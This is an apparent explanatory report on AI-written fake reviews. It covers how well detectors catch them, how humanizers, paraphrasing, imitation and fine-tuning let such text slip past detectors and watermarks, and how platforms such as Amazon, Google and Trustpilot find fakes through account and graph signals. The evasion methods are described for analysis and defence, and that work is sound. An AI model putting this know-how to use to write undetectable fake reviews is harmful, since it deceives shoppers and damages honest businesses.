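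The machine-written texts were also fairly easy to detect. The prompt contained a topic, a length and an instruction to be "clear and human-like", but no request for slang or misspellings. One of the short samples printed in the paper is Claude's refusal to write a joke, which nobody would post as a review. Meng and colleagues' o1 reviews, written to imitate the roughness of real ones, might have been harder to detect. No one appears to have run the commercial detectors on those reviews, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between people and software is due to the software.

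Jabarian and Imas recommend that a buyer first decide what false positive rate is tolerable and then compare how much machine-written text each detector misses at that rate. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of machine-written texts, whichever model wrote them, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because it could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. Its scores bunched so closely at the two extremes that every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a false positive rate of 0.7%. At a limit of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 3%.

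Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the rates Jabarian and Imas paid, checking 100,000 Amazon reviews would cost about $380 with Pangram, $700 with Originality.ai and $960 with GPTZero.

A later test by the research institute Epoch AI used versions of the same three products from June 2026 and newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't include reviews, but covered blogs, fiction and scientific writing in passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1% of the text that the models had written from a basic prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. (Zero in 495 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 600 false accusations in 100,000 texts.)

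A low rate of false alarms does not by itself make a detector good, since a program that never flags anything raises no false alarms. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* makes this point about a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts as human.

### Short reviews

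Short texts are harder to classify because each word supplies only a little evidence. If every word contributed independently, the total evidence would grow in proportion to the number of words, n, and the random variation in proportion to √n, so the separation between human and machine scores would grow in proportion to √n. The separation would be about five times as large for reviews of 700 words, like those in Gupta and Ishihara's test, as for reviews of 30 words, the average length in Meng and colleagues' Amazon sample (√(700/30) ≈ 4.8). Words in a sentence aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

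Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words separately. On Amazon reviews of this length, Pangram's false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 1.9%, and it still missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. GPTZero flagged 3% of the human reviews and missed up to 13% of the machine-written ones. On short restaurant reviews, GPTZero missed up to 20% and Pangram up to 7%. The researchers left out Originality.ai because some of the passages were too short for it to score.

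These percentages come from small samples, judging by the figures about 67 short Amazon reviews and 30 short restaurant reviews. One more mistake on a restaurant review would change a rate by more than 3 points. Even so, they show that detection at this length is possible, at least when the prompt is plain. Schäfer and colleagues' detector also lost less than one percentage point on reviews of 20 to 100 words. But a review that just says "Great product, fast delivery" contains almost nothing to show whether a person or a machine wrote it.

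A site could combine an account's short reviews and check them as one text. This would help against a fraudster who posts as the same invented reviewer for months, but not against one who floods the site from accounts that each post once.

### Rewriting and imitation

A humanizer is a program that rewrites machine-written text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put all their machine-written texts through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed 64% to 68% of the Amazon reviews, compared with 5% or less before. Originality.ai missed 4% to 9% of the Amazon reviews and up to 21% of the restaurant reviews. Pangram missed at most 5% of either kind. Whether a humanizer works therefore depends heavily on the detector. If the detector a review site uses is on sale, a fraudster can try several humanizers against it.

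Fraudsters can also have a model paraphrase a genuine review. According to Hospitality Today's *Paraphrased fake reviews*, existing detectors have more trouble with such reviews than with those a model writes from scratch, because the paraphrase keeps the style and sentiment of the original. The article describes a new method, based on patterns in the text, that scored over 90% on the main measures of accuracy. A paraphrased review can also contain plausible details, because they come from a real guest's stay, though perhaps at a different hotel.

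There is less evidence on light editing by hand, which neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested. Changing a few words in a 700-word review leaves most of the machine's wording in place, but the same changes could replace a large part of a 30-word one.

Imitating a particular person makes detection harder too. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by a published author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these pieces, compared with 1% or less for basic prompts on similar topics. They missed scientific writing most often, at 24% to 29%. For blogs, probably the closest of the three genres to reviews, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine, as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

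*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) offers an explanation, based on imitations of literary works and blogs. Some features that usually distinguish machine text from human text point the other way when a model imitates a person, which the paper calls the "feature-inversion trap". Suppose a detector has learned to treat varied vocabulary as a sign of machine text. If a model imitates a repetitive reviewer and exaggerates the repetition, the detector will rate the imitation as more human than the reviewer's own writing.

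Fine-tuning can make machine-written text much harder to detect than prompting can, as Pangram showed when it failed on the fine-tuned literary imitations by Chakrabarty and colleagues. None of these studies repeated that test with reviews, but a group flooding a site with fake reviews could fine-tune one model on thousands of ordinary customers' reviews, as Peng and colleagues did for a recommender system, and then use it for every account. A detector's high score on text from standard chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a determined fraudster's reviews.

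### What watermarks can add

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In a simple version, the model uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can calculate what share of the words come from the favoured halves. That share should be about 50% in human writing and higher in watermarked text.

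Suppose a watermarked model picks words from the favoured half 70% of the time. A 30-word review would then contain about 21 favoured words, instead of the 15 expected by chance. About 2% of human reviews of that length would also reach 21, so this is only modest evidence of a watermark. A 300-word review would contain about 210 favoured words instead of 150, which would practically never happen by chance. Short reviews are therefore harder to identify with watermarks, as they are with classifiers, although the false positive rate for watermarks is easier to calculate in advance.

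A watermark helps only if the model adds one, and a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually leave the watermark out. Google marks text from Gemini with a watermark called SynthID, but humanizers, which rewrite machine text, can remove it, according to Pangram's *The State of Academic Integrity and AI Detection 2025*. Pangram has an interest in this claim because it sells detectors that don't depend on watermarks, but rewriting does replace the word choices that carry the watermark.

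A watermark gives a site good evidence that a particular company's model produced the words, but the site learns very little from not finding one. Watermarks may be most likely to catch people who aren't trying to hide anything, such as a customer who asks Gemini to tidy up a complaint and pastes in the answer.

### When machine-written reviews are rare

How far a site can trust any of these detectors also depends on what share of its reviews are machine-written. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 reviews, catches 90% of the machine-written ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

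| | 10% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written reviews | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Human-written reviews | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 900 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns. With p as the base rate, H as the share of machine-written reviews caught and F as the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

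p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

Half the flags are wrong when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at p = F/(H + F). For this detector, that is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If a smaller share of reviews is machine-written, a flagged review was probably written by a person.

When machine-written reviews are rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few of them. If 1% of reviews are machine-written, a detector that caught them all but also flagged 1% of human-written reviews would be right in only 50% of its flags. If it caught 90% of them and flagged 0.1% of human-written reviews, it would be right in 90% of its flags.

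In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram caught over 99% of the machine-written Amazon reviews and flagged 0.5% of the human ones. If 1% of reviews were machine-written, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but only about 35% would be correct for reviews of fewer than 50 words, where it flagged 1.9% of the human ones. Those rates come from small samples and tuned thresholds, but they show how much the reliability of a flag depends on the review's length.

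The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how common machine-written reviews are. In the table's second column, where the true share is 1%, the detector flags 1,890 reviews, or 1.9% of the total. An estimate based on the flagged share would therefore be nearly double the true share. When the true share is 10%, the detector flags 9.9%, which is almost right because the misses and false positives nearly cancel out.

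### The same words, honest or fake

Suppose a hotel guest gives a model five notes and posts the paragraph it writes: the room was clean, the lift was broken, breakfast ended at nine, the staff were kind, four stars. Someone who has never been to the hotel invents the same notes, gives them to the same model, and gets and posts the same paragraph. The first review is AI-assisted and genuine, and the second is fake. A detector that examines only the text must classify both the same way, however accurate it is, because the text is identical.

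Researchers can tell different kinds of machine-written review apart because they know how they made each one, but readers of a review site see only the finished text. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) distinguishes reviews that customers refine with AI from reviews that a platform generates directly from structured data.

Better software might be able to estimate how much of the writing a model did. The detector in *Sem-Detect* sorts peer reviews into three classes, and its average F1 across them was 0.84 under familiar conditions and 0.68 with new models and prompts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* bases the claim in its title on the finding that classifiers can't yet reliably separate polished human text from generated text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that organisations which want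 to allow help with grammar should set a low limit on false positives, since a cautious detector is less likely to flag light corrections. However, it may also miss more text that a model wrote in full.

Even a perfect measure of how much of a review a model wrote would not show whether the review is genuine. A fraudster can write a false review by hand and use a model only to correct the spelling, and software that permits polishing would let that review through. To confirm that a reviewer was a customer, a site needs evidence from outside the text, such as a booking or purchase record.

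## How many machine-written reviews are there, and whom do they harm?

A review site can't count the fakes it misses, and it usually can't be sure which reviews a language model wrote. The number of reviews it removes is therefore a poor guide to how many fakes remain or how many reviews are machine-written. That number includes fakes written by people, and it leaves out machine-written reviews that got past the filters and honest AI-assisted reviews on sites that allow them.

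### Why removals rise

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). In 2024 it removed 4.5 million, about 7.4% of the 61 million reviews it reported for that year. The site's growth explains little of the rise, since submissions grew by 15% and removals by 73%.

The number of fakes a site removes is the number submitted multiplied by the share it catches, and only the number removed is public. Suppose 9 million fakes arrived in 2024 and Trustpilot caught half of them. The 2025 removal figure could then mean that another 9 million arrived and Trustpilot caught 87%, leaving 1.2 million on the site. It could also mean that 15.6 million arrived and Trustpilot still caught half, leaving 7.8 million.

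Trustpilot has offered both explanations. It said better systems had led to a 53% increase in automatic removals in 2024, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. A year later, it warned that "bad actors" were using AI to deceive people on a larger scale.

The share of removals made by software gives a hint about which explanation is right. Software made 90% of the removals in 2024 and 91% in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). The share was about 82% in 2023, judging by an earlier Trustpilot report that Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) cite in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. The 2023 totals below are estimates calculated from that share and the 53% increase.

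| Year | Removed by software | Removed in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 2.6 million | about 0.6 million |
| 2024 | about 4.1 million | about 0.45 million |
| 2025 | about 7.1 million | about 0.7 million |

In 2024, Trustpilot's software removed many more reviews while other removals fell, as would happen if better software were catching fakes that staff used to find. In 2025, both kinds of removal rose. The simplest explanation is more fraud, though Trustpilot may also have given its investigators more time or applied its rules more strictly.

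Some fake reviews clearly get past the platforms' filters. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business with a 4.9-star rating from 974 reviews, despite a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour. Of its five-star ratings, 91% came from people who had never reviewed any other business. One-time reviewers are common on Trustpilot, but the first reviews that more than 23 million people posted there in 2025 made up only about a third of the year's submissions. Trustpilot removed suspected fake reviews of the businesses in the investigation after Which? raised them.

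Many of the fakes that sites remove have nothing to do with AI. When a restaurant gets into the news, strangers sometimes post negative reviews on its Yelp page. Yelp placed 920 alerts for this kind of activity in 2024 and removed more than 41,500 reviews over incidents that began on social media, according to Gazetteer SF's *Cleaning up after Yelp brigades*. Reviews by people who never ate at the restaurant are fake even if they were written without a language model.

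### How many are fake, and how many are machine-written

The UK government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party sites is likely fake. Trustpilot's 11% is close to this, but it is the share of reviews that Trustpilot had removed.

Fake reviews were common long before ChatGPT. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that Yelp had filtered about 16% of its restaurant reviews, and used those reviews as a stand-in for fakes. Yelp's filter misses some fakes and catches some real reviews, so the true share of fakes may have been higher or lower. That share may also differ from the share of reviews written by machines.

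The obvious way to estimate the machine-written share is to run a detector over a large sample, but the share it flags needs correcting for the detector's errors. With H again as the share of machine-written reviews caught and F as the false positive rate, the corrected estimate is

(share flagged − F) / (H − F)

The correction works only if H and F are right for the site being studied. Trustpilot reviews average about 33 words, and on Amazon reviews that short, Pangram's false positive rate was 1.9%, compared with 0.5% overall. Anyone who ran such a detector on Trustpilot and corrected with the 0.5% rate might estimate that about 1.4% of reviews were machine-written even if none were.

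Trends in the share of reviews that a detector flags can also mislead. Suppose the machine-written share rises from 5% to 10% in a year, while new models reduce the proportion of these reviews that the detector catches from 90% to 45%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 5.4% of all reviews in both years, so the machine-written share seems not to have grown.

### What happened on Trustpilot when new models came out

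Lerman and colleagues studied machine-written reviews without using detectors. They reasoned that if people use OpenAI's models to write fake reviews, review sites should change when a better or cheaper model appears. From 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews posted in 2023 and 2024, they selected those from the seven days before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model.

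Reviews change from week to week for many reasons, so the researchers needed a comparison group. About 60% of the reviews were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed purchase or experience, and these should contain few fakes. The researchers subtracted the change in verified reviews (V) from the change in unverified ones (U):

effect = (U after − U before) − (V after − V before)

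This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. The researchers also adjusted for differences between companies and between calendar weeks. The one-star share of unverified reviews rose by about 0.21 percentage points, while that of verified reviews fell by 0.13, so the effect was 0.34 points. By the same calculation, the five-star share fell by 0.46 points and the average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The change was largest three to five days after the event. It came mostly from new models, and price cuts alone made little difference.

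These effects are small. The sample contains roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from the weeks after the ten dates, so 0.34 points would be about 1,900 extra one-star reviews. The real number could be quite different, because the calculation gives a company's quiet days as much weight as its busy ones. Lerman and colleagues call their result a lower bound on AI activity, since they can't see the reviews that Trustpilot removed or the machine-written ones that would have appeared anyway. They say they can't estimate how common machine-written reviews are on the site.

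They suspect that firms were using the models to attack competitors. Fake complaints are harder to trace than fake praise, because they could have come from anyone, while a business is an obvious suspect when the praise is for itself. A convincing, detailed complaint is also harder to write than generic praise, so better models may help more with complaints. But they acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise, which would leave the complaints behind.

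Another explanation involves no fraud. A new model also makes it easier for a customer who really received a broken kettle to write an angry review. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower than verified ones, so if unhappy customers began drafting their complaints with ChatGPT, the results might look much the same, and the data don't identify who wrote a review or why.

The other evidence is mixed. Lerman and colleagues expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another, but they found no significant change in the reviews' similarity, length, or overall number. After new models came out, however, companies were more likely to receive 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a single day, which could be a sign of flooding. The fall in ratings was concentrated among companies with the fewest reviews in the analysis (50 to 80 over the two years) and those with the most (at least 431).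 The researchers think this pattern makes a general change in Trustpilot's filtering a less likely cause.

An earlier study by Gambetti and Han, which Lerman and colleagues cite, found nearly the opposite. The reviews it identified as machine-written tended to have higher ratings than authentic ones and to come from accounts with little history. They also seemed more common at businesses with fewer visitors. Both findings could be true, since different sites attract different kinds of fraud, but together they are a reason not to assume that machine-written fakes are mostly praise or mostly attacks.

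### What fake reviews cost buyers

Jesper Akesson, Robert Metcalfe and colleagues tested how fake reviews affect what people buy. Some participants saw fake written reviews or inflated star ratings while shopping, and others saw no fakes. A few also received advice on how to spot fakes. According to Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022), fake written reviews made shoppers 7 percentage points more likely to pick a faulty product. Shoppers who saw inflated star ratings were also less likely to choose a better product.

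In a separate survey, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for the items. Fake reviews led them to overpay by about 12% on average, or $6 on a $50 toaster. People who used Amazon more often were more likely to be affected by fake ratings, and Metcalfe noted that most economists would have expected the opposite. Perhaps regular customers rely on the stars and no longer look much further.

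Axios reported these results in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, so they concern fake reviews in general. They don't show whether machine-written fakes sway shoppers more than those by paid writers. Meng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this either, because it tested only whether readers could recognise machine-written reviews. On Reddit, machine-written comments changed people's minds far more often than human ones did, but political arguments are not much like product reviews. If the two kinds of fake are equally persuasive, language models harm buyers mainly by increasing the number of fakes.

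Buyers also lose out if they stop believing honest reviews. Susan Mudambi and David Schuff, who have studied online reviews for years, published a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 titled "Online consumer reviews can no longer be trusted", though their argument is milder than that. According to Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026), they think that reviews still have some worth, but that review systems are increasingly vulnerable to manipulation and that shoppers, platforms and businesses need to get better at evaluating them. General distrust would probably hurt new businesses most because, unlike well-known brands, they can't sell products without reviews.

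### Whether fake praise pays

Sellers who buy fake praise seem to gain from it, at least for a while. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had sought fake reviews through private Facebook pages, and reports that the fakes worked "tremendously well" for them. The researchers also tracked close competitors and concluded that fake reviews distort what people buy and what they pay. In a related study, described in INFORMS's *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*, research assistants joined the groups to record which products sellers were buying reviews for and when. Average ratings and review counts rose significantly, though only in the short term, and the manipulation increased sales.

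A study by Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, seems to point the other way. Cao examined what happens when Yelp puts a "Consumer Alert" banner, usually for about 90 days, on the page of a business it suspects of manipulating reviews. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that using fake praise can damage a business's reputation and lose customers' trust. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, likewise found that consumers penalise businesses with such alerts, while the platform's reputation improves.

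These findings are compatible, because the Amazon research measures what fake reviews earn while they work, and the Yelp research measures what a business loses once the site publicly accuses it. If fakes earn G when they go unnoticed and an alert costs L, a seller who thinks only about money would buy them as long as the chance of an alert is below G/(G + L), since they would then pay on average. An alert that costs three times what the fakes earn would deter only sellers who think their chance of getting one is at least one in four.

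Machine-written text may not change those odds much. Cao said that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners, and that it also reportedly screens reviews for AI-generated language. A well-written fake may get past the screening, but a competitor who notices forty new five-star reviews in a week can report them without reading the text.

### Fake complaints

Fake reviews also harm businesses that had no part in them. The World Economic Forum's *Fake online reviews cost $152 billion a year* (2021) mentions an Australian plastic surgeon who claimed to have lost 23% of business in the week after a fake review appeared. Super Mario Plumbing, a Californian company, said in a court case that a competitor's fake review had cut its business by 25% and forced it to reduce two employees' work. These are the businesses' own estimates, and a company seeking damages has a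 reason to blame the review for the whole loss. But one fake review could still hurt such a business, because a plumber or surgeon may have only a few dozen reviews and customers have good reason to read the worst of them.

Luca and Zervas found that restaurants became more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they faced more competition. This fits Lerman and colleagues' suspicion about rivals, though the finding dates from when people had to write each complaint by hand. A fraudster can also make money from a convincing complaint before posting it, by demanding payment to hold it back. Language models make such a threat easier to carry out, since the fraudster can produce thirty different grievances in a few minutes.

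Fake negative reviews don't always hurt their target. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied Apple's App Store and found that manipulated reviews raised an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Perhaps a burst of reviews makes an app look popular, whatever they contain. The same probably isn't true of plumbers, because people hire a plumber when they need one, whereas they may try an app out of curiosity, often for free.

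### The person whose name is on the review

Impersonation is hard to measure with any of these methods. A removal total doesn't separate forged reviews under real people's names from reviews by invented customers. Methods based on rating changes miss impersonation too. If a restaurant has 400 reviews and an average of 4.0 stars, one forged five-star review raises the average to about 4.002. The forgery does its damage by misleading the few hundred people who trust the supposed author.

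The celebrity reviews of the Toronto window company show that fraudsters do use real people's names, but whoever wrote them apparently didn't try to copy how those people write. Experiments like Shi and colleagues' show that a model can sometimes imitate a person well enough to fool friends, but they don't measure how often anyone does this in fake reviews.

An imitation doesn't have to be perfect to harm the reviewer. Followers who book a bad hotel because of a forged review may blame the person it imitates. If the platform notices the fake, it may suspend the reviewer's account, including years of honest reviews. Reviewers who earn a living from recommendations have more to lose than occasional reviewers, and they are also more useful to imitate.

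### When an AI assistant reads the reviews

Many shoppers now ask an AI assistant what to buy, and the assistant may use reviews in its answer. The marketing agency Seer Interactive examined 804,491 such answers about 1,926 brands for Trustpilot in March 2026. Across four AI platforms, the answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site, according to Business Quarter. In a separate survey of 504 people in the UK, 88% of those who use AI for commercial research said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review sites.

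Trustpilot also tells businesses that setting up a profile can raise the rate at which AI tools cite them from 1% to 53.5%, and to 75.3% if they collect more than 80 reviews and reply regularly. Trustpilot has an interest in these figures, and brands with busy profiles are probably already better known, so the profile may account for only part of the difference. AI tools can also cite a business without recommending it. But a business that believes the figures has a new reason to quickly get more than 80 reviews, which a language model can write in an afternoon.

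If those reviews are fake, a summary can hide the signs. Suppose 60 of a vacuum cleaner's 200 reviews are machine-written praise for its battery, all posted in the same week from accounts with no other reviews. A shopper who scrolls through the page might notice this pattern, but one who asks an assistant may learn only that customers like the battery.

An assistant could check for such patterns itself if it has access to the dates and accounts, but it may not be able to identify machine-written reviews from the text alone. The chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested in 2025 missed most of them. Newer models may do better, though an assistant asked to summarise reviews has no particular reason to check whether they are genuine.

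## What do review platforms check, allow and remove?

A review platform can use more than a review's text to judge it. The platform can see which account posted the review, what that account has reviewed before, and usually which device and internet connection the person used. Shoppers, chatbots and outside detection companies see very little of this. According to ABC News, Amazon said outside analysts can go wrong because they lack "access to data signals that indicate patterns of abuse". That is a fair point, but the same lack of access prevents outsiders from checking how well Amazon uses those signals.

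### Evidence that readers can't see

Amazon's software starts assessing a review when the customer clicks "Write Review", before there is any text. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the software uses ties to other accounts, sign-in activity, the customer's review history and reports of abuse from other shoppers. Amazon also has its own sales records, and it marks a review as a verified purchase only if the reviewer bought the item on Amazon and paid a price available to most shoppers. The price condition presumably stops sellers from getting the mark by giving products away through private discount codes.

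Google doesn't sell the meals and haircuts that people review on Google Maps, so it depends more on accounts and devices to check reviews. A reviewer can post under a nickname such as "Eager Elf", but Google still connects the review to the person's Google Account. Google may also see that forty accounts with different names are on one machine, which readers can't see. Its policy, *Prohibited & restricted content*, bans people from using several accounts to manipulate a rating and from posting through an emulator, a program that lets a computer pass for a phone.

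Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that the company's system relies less and less on a review's content and more on how the person posts it (in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*). The company looks for sudden spikes in submissions and for attempts to hide an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It also uses behavioural biometrics, which measure habits such as how a person types or moves around a page. Its investigators pose as brokers to catch paid reviewers. Once such a reviewer posts a first paid review, Tripadvisor can use hundreds of data points about that review to find the same person's earlier work.

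A better language model doesn't change any of these traces, but they don't expose a real customer who posts from their own phone after someone has told them what to write. In April 2026, Google banned merchants from telling staff to collect a set number of reviews, or reviews that mention an employee by name. Google mainly detects manipulation through unusual volumes, timing and shared devices, so a manager who coaches staff verbally leaves few signs (PPC Land, 2026).

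### How links between reviews expose fakes

Amazon and Trustpilot both use graph-based detection, in which software works with a set of points, some of them linked, and assesses each point partly by what it is linked to. Neither company publishes the details, but *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called FraudSquad.

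Each point in FraudSquad's graph is a review. The system links two reviews if the same user wrote them, if they give the same product the same number of stars, or if they were posted for the same product in the same month. BERT, a small language model, converts the text of each review into a list of numbers. FraudSquad adds the moderators' label, fake or normal, if the review has one, though most don't.

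A neural network then updates each review's list using the reviews linked to it. Some of these neighbours matter more than others, so the network calculates a relevance score s for each and gives neighbour j the weight

exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Suppose a review has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network uses these weights to average the neighbours' lists, then blends the result with the review's own list in proportions learned during training. It does this twice, so the review also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. A last step converts the resulting list into a probability that the review is fake. A bland five-star review can get a high probability because it sits among several known fakes.

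To test the system, Liu and colleagues began with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022. They chose 500 products with poor ratings and few reviews, and had three freely available models each write about 2,500 positive reviews of them. The prompt contained the product description and one genuine review. They then simulated a fraudster who had taken over the accounts of active customers. Each account posted two of the fake reviews with five-star ratings within five days of the product's first real review.

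The researchers trained FraudSquad on the labels of only 1% of the reviews, about 890, of which roughly 25 were fake, and set aside another 9% for validation. They also tested it on fakes written by people. One collection came from Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels, and another from paid campaigns on a Chinese question-and-answer site. In each test, FraudSquad flagged a fixed share of the posts, starting with the most suspicious.

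| Test data | Share fake | Share flagged | Flags that were correct | Fakes caught | Correct flags, best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fakes by Qwen2 | 2.8% | 3% | 92.4% | 99.0% | 48.1% |
| Amazon, fakes by Llama 3 | 2.8% | 3% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 78.2% |
| Amazon, fakes by a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 2.8% | 3% | 89.5% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| Yelp hotels | 13.3% | 15% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
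| Chinese question-and-answer site | 34.2% | 30% | 99.9% | 87.7% | 69.6% |

The Amazon results are nearly as good as they could be. If 2.8% of reviews are fake and a system must flag 3%, at most about 93% of its flags can be correct. One rival system that used only the text caught between 56% and 58% of the fakes.

The task was probably easier in the simulation than it would be on a real site. All the fakes came from one prompt and gave five stars to products that real customers disliked. Liu and colleagues' description also suggests that each account posted both of its fakes about the same product, and few real customers review a product twice. A fraudster who varied the stars and dates would leave weaker links.

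FraudSquad did much worse on Yelp. Of the hotel reviews it flagged, 34% were correctly flagged, compared with about 13% if it had flagged 15% of the reviews at random. A site that deleted reviews on this basis would still be wrong two times in three. The test counted a review as fake if Yelp's own software had filtered it. That software uses hundreds of signals, many of which are missing from the public data, and it may have mislabeled some of the reviews that FraudSquad appeared to get wrong.

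On the Chinese site, the system caught almost as many fakes as its limited number of flags allowed, even though people had written them all. Liu and colleagues found that adding the links helped most with human-written fakes. Coordination seems to give a campaign away, whether people or machines write the text.

Fraudsters may also let AI agents run the accounts, and agents can behave more like individual customers than crude scripts do. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) argue in *TH-GNN* that software can't detect coordination if it analyses only text, or detect text that doesn't fit the rest of an account's behaviour if it analyses only links. Their system uses both text and links, along with the timing of each user's activity, which can reveal sudden bursts. Its average F1 across five kinds of attack and four datasets was 0.870. On attacks by one type of agent, it beat the best text-only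 system by about 11 percentage points.

### Floods, invented reviewers and real names

Flooding is the easiest to detect because it needs many reviews. If a plumber averages two reviews a week and customers post independently, the chance of getting 19 or more in one week is less than one in a trillion. Real customers aren't fully independent, because a discount or a news story can lead many of them to post at once. A spike therefore shows that something unusual is happening, but not which reviews are false.

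*New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) explains that when Google detects a spike in reviews, it removes those it considers fake, pauses new reviews for the whole page, alerts the owner and shows visitors a banner. During the pause, honest customers can't post either. A fraudster can avoid causing a spike by spreading the reviews over months, but still needs many accounts, which tend to share devices or clients. Yelp puts a public alert on a business's page if many suspicious positive reviews come from a single IP address. A shared address isn't conclusive evidence of fraud, because diners who use a restaurant's wifi also share one.

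An invented reviewer with a long record doesn't cause a spike in reviews and may have a convincing account history. Its weak point is usually the list of clients it has reviewed. One of the Facebook profiles that Which? found had reviewed a mobile mechanic in west London, a bed shop near Leeds, a wheel repair service in Texas, a bail bondsman in Connecticut and a removal company in Canada. A language model could have written each of those reviews well, but the combination would have been just as implausible. A fraudster who runs one persona from one phone and reviews places in one city would raise little suspicion. Detection becomes more likely when several personas praise the same clients.

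A hijacked account has a real history and real purchases, so most of the platform's evidence makes a forged review look genuine. The useful signs of a hijacking are a login from an unfamiliar device or country, and a review of something the owner never bought. If the hijacker buys the product through the account, the order should appear in the owner's records. Nothing looks unusual if the forger is a partner or flatmate using the owner's phone.

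A single forged review under a copied profile probably gives the platform less evidence to detect than any other use of machine-written text. The forger never uses the real reviewer's account, so there is no strange login to notice. The platform sees a new account with an ordinary name, and many people share names. One review on a new account also doesn't create a spike or a cluster of linked accounts. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* ban impersonation, but somebody who knows the real reviewer may have to report it.

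### Could a site check the reviewer's style?

A platform could use authorship verification to compare each new review with the account's older ones and hold back any that seem to be by someone else. Amazon's and Tripadvisor's descriptions of their checks don't mention this method. Its errors would be a serious problem if a site applied it to every reviewer.

In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, the best verification network measured two reviews by one person as closer than two by different people about 96% of the time. If the distances for same-author and different-author pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of people's own reviews would catch about 56% of reviews by a stranger. More than 100 million Amazon customers left a review or rating in 2023. If a site applied this threshold to 100 million reviews a year, 10,000 of them from hijackers, it would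 catch about 5,600 of the hijackers' reviews and flag about a million honest ones, or nearly 180 honest reviews for each hijacker's review caught.

Those figures are for long reviews, and a 30-word review gives verification software much less text to analyze. A forger who imitates the victim may also pass more often than a stranger would. Gemini passed the test in about a third of attempts, although the other models seldom did.

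The style check makes more sense as a second step. Suppose a platform first uses unfamiliar logins to narrow the 100 million reviews to 100,000, including 8,000 of the 10,000 forgeries. The same check would then catch about 4,500 forgeries and wrongly flag about 900 honest reviews, so five in six of its flags would be right, mostly because of the login data.

The harm from wrongly flagging a genuine review depends on what the site does next. The site could hold the review and ask the customer to confirm it by phone, which takes a minute. Deleting the review is worse for the customer. If Amazon rejects a review for breaking its guidelines, the customer can't review that product again.

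The writing style on an account can also change for honest reasons. Several members of a family may share the account, or a non-native speaker's reviews may suddenly read differently once they start using a model to polish them. A site that allows AI assistance would therefore wrongly suspect some customers for using it. Style checks would suit well-known reviewers best, since they have plenty of text to compare and the most to lose from imitation, and a site could let them choose whether to have their reviews checked.

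### What the written rules allow

The five largest review platforms discussed so far all require reviews to be based on a real experience, but they differ on whether a customer may use a language model to describe it.

| Platform | Review that a model wrote | Real experience, polished with a model |
|---|---|---|
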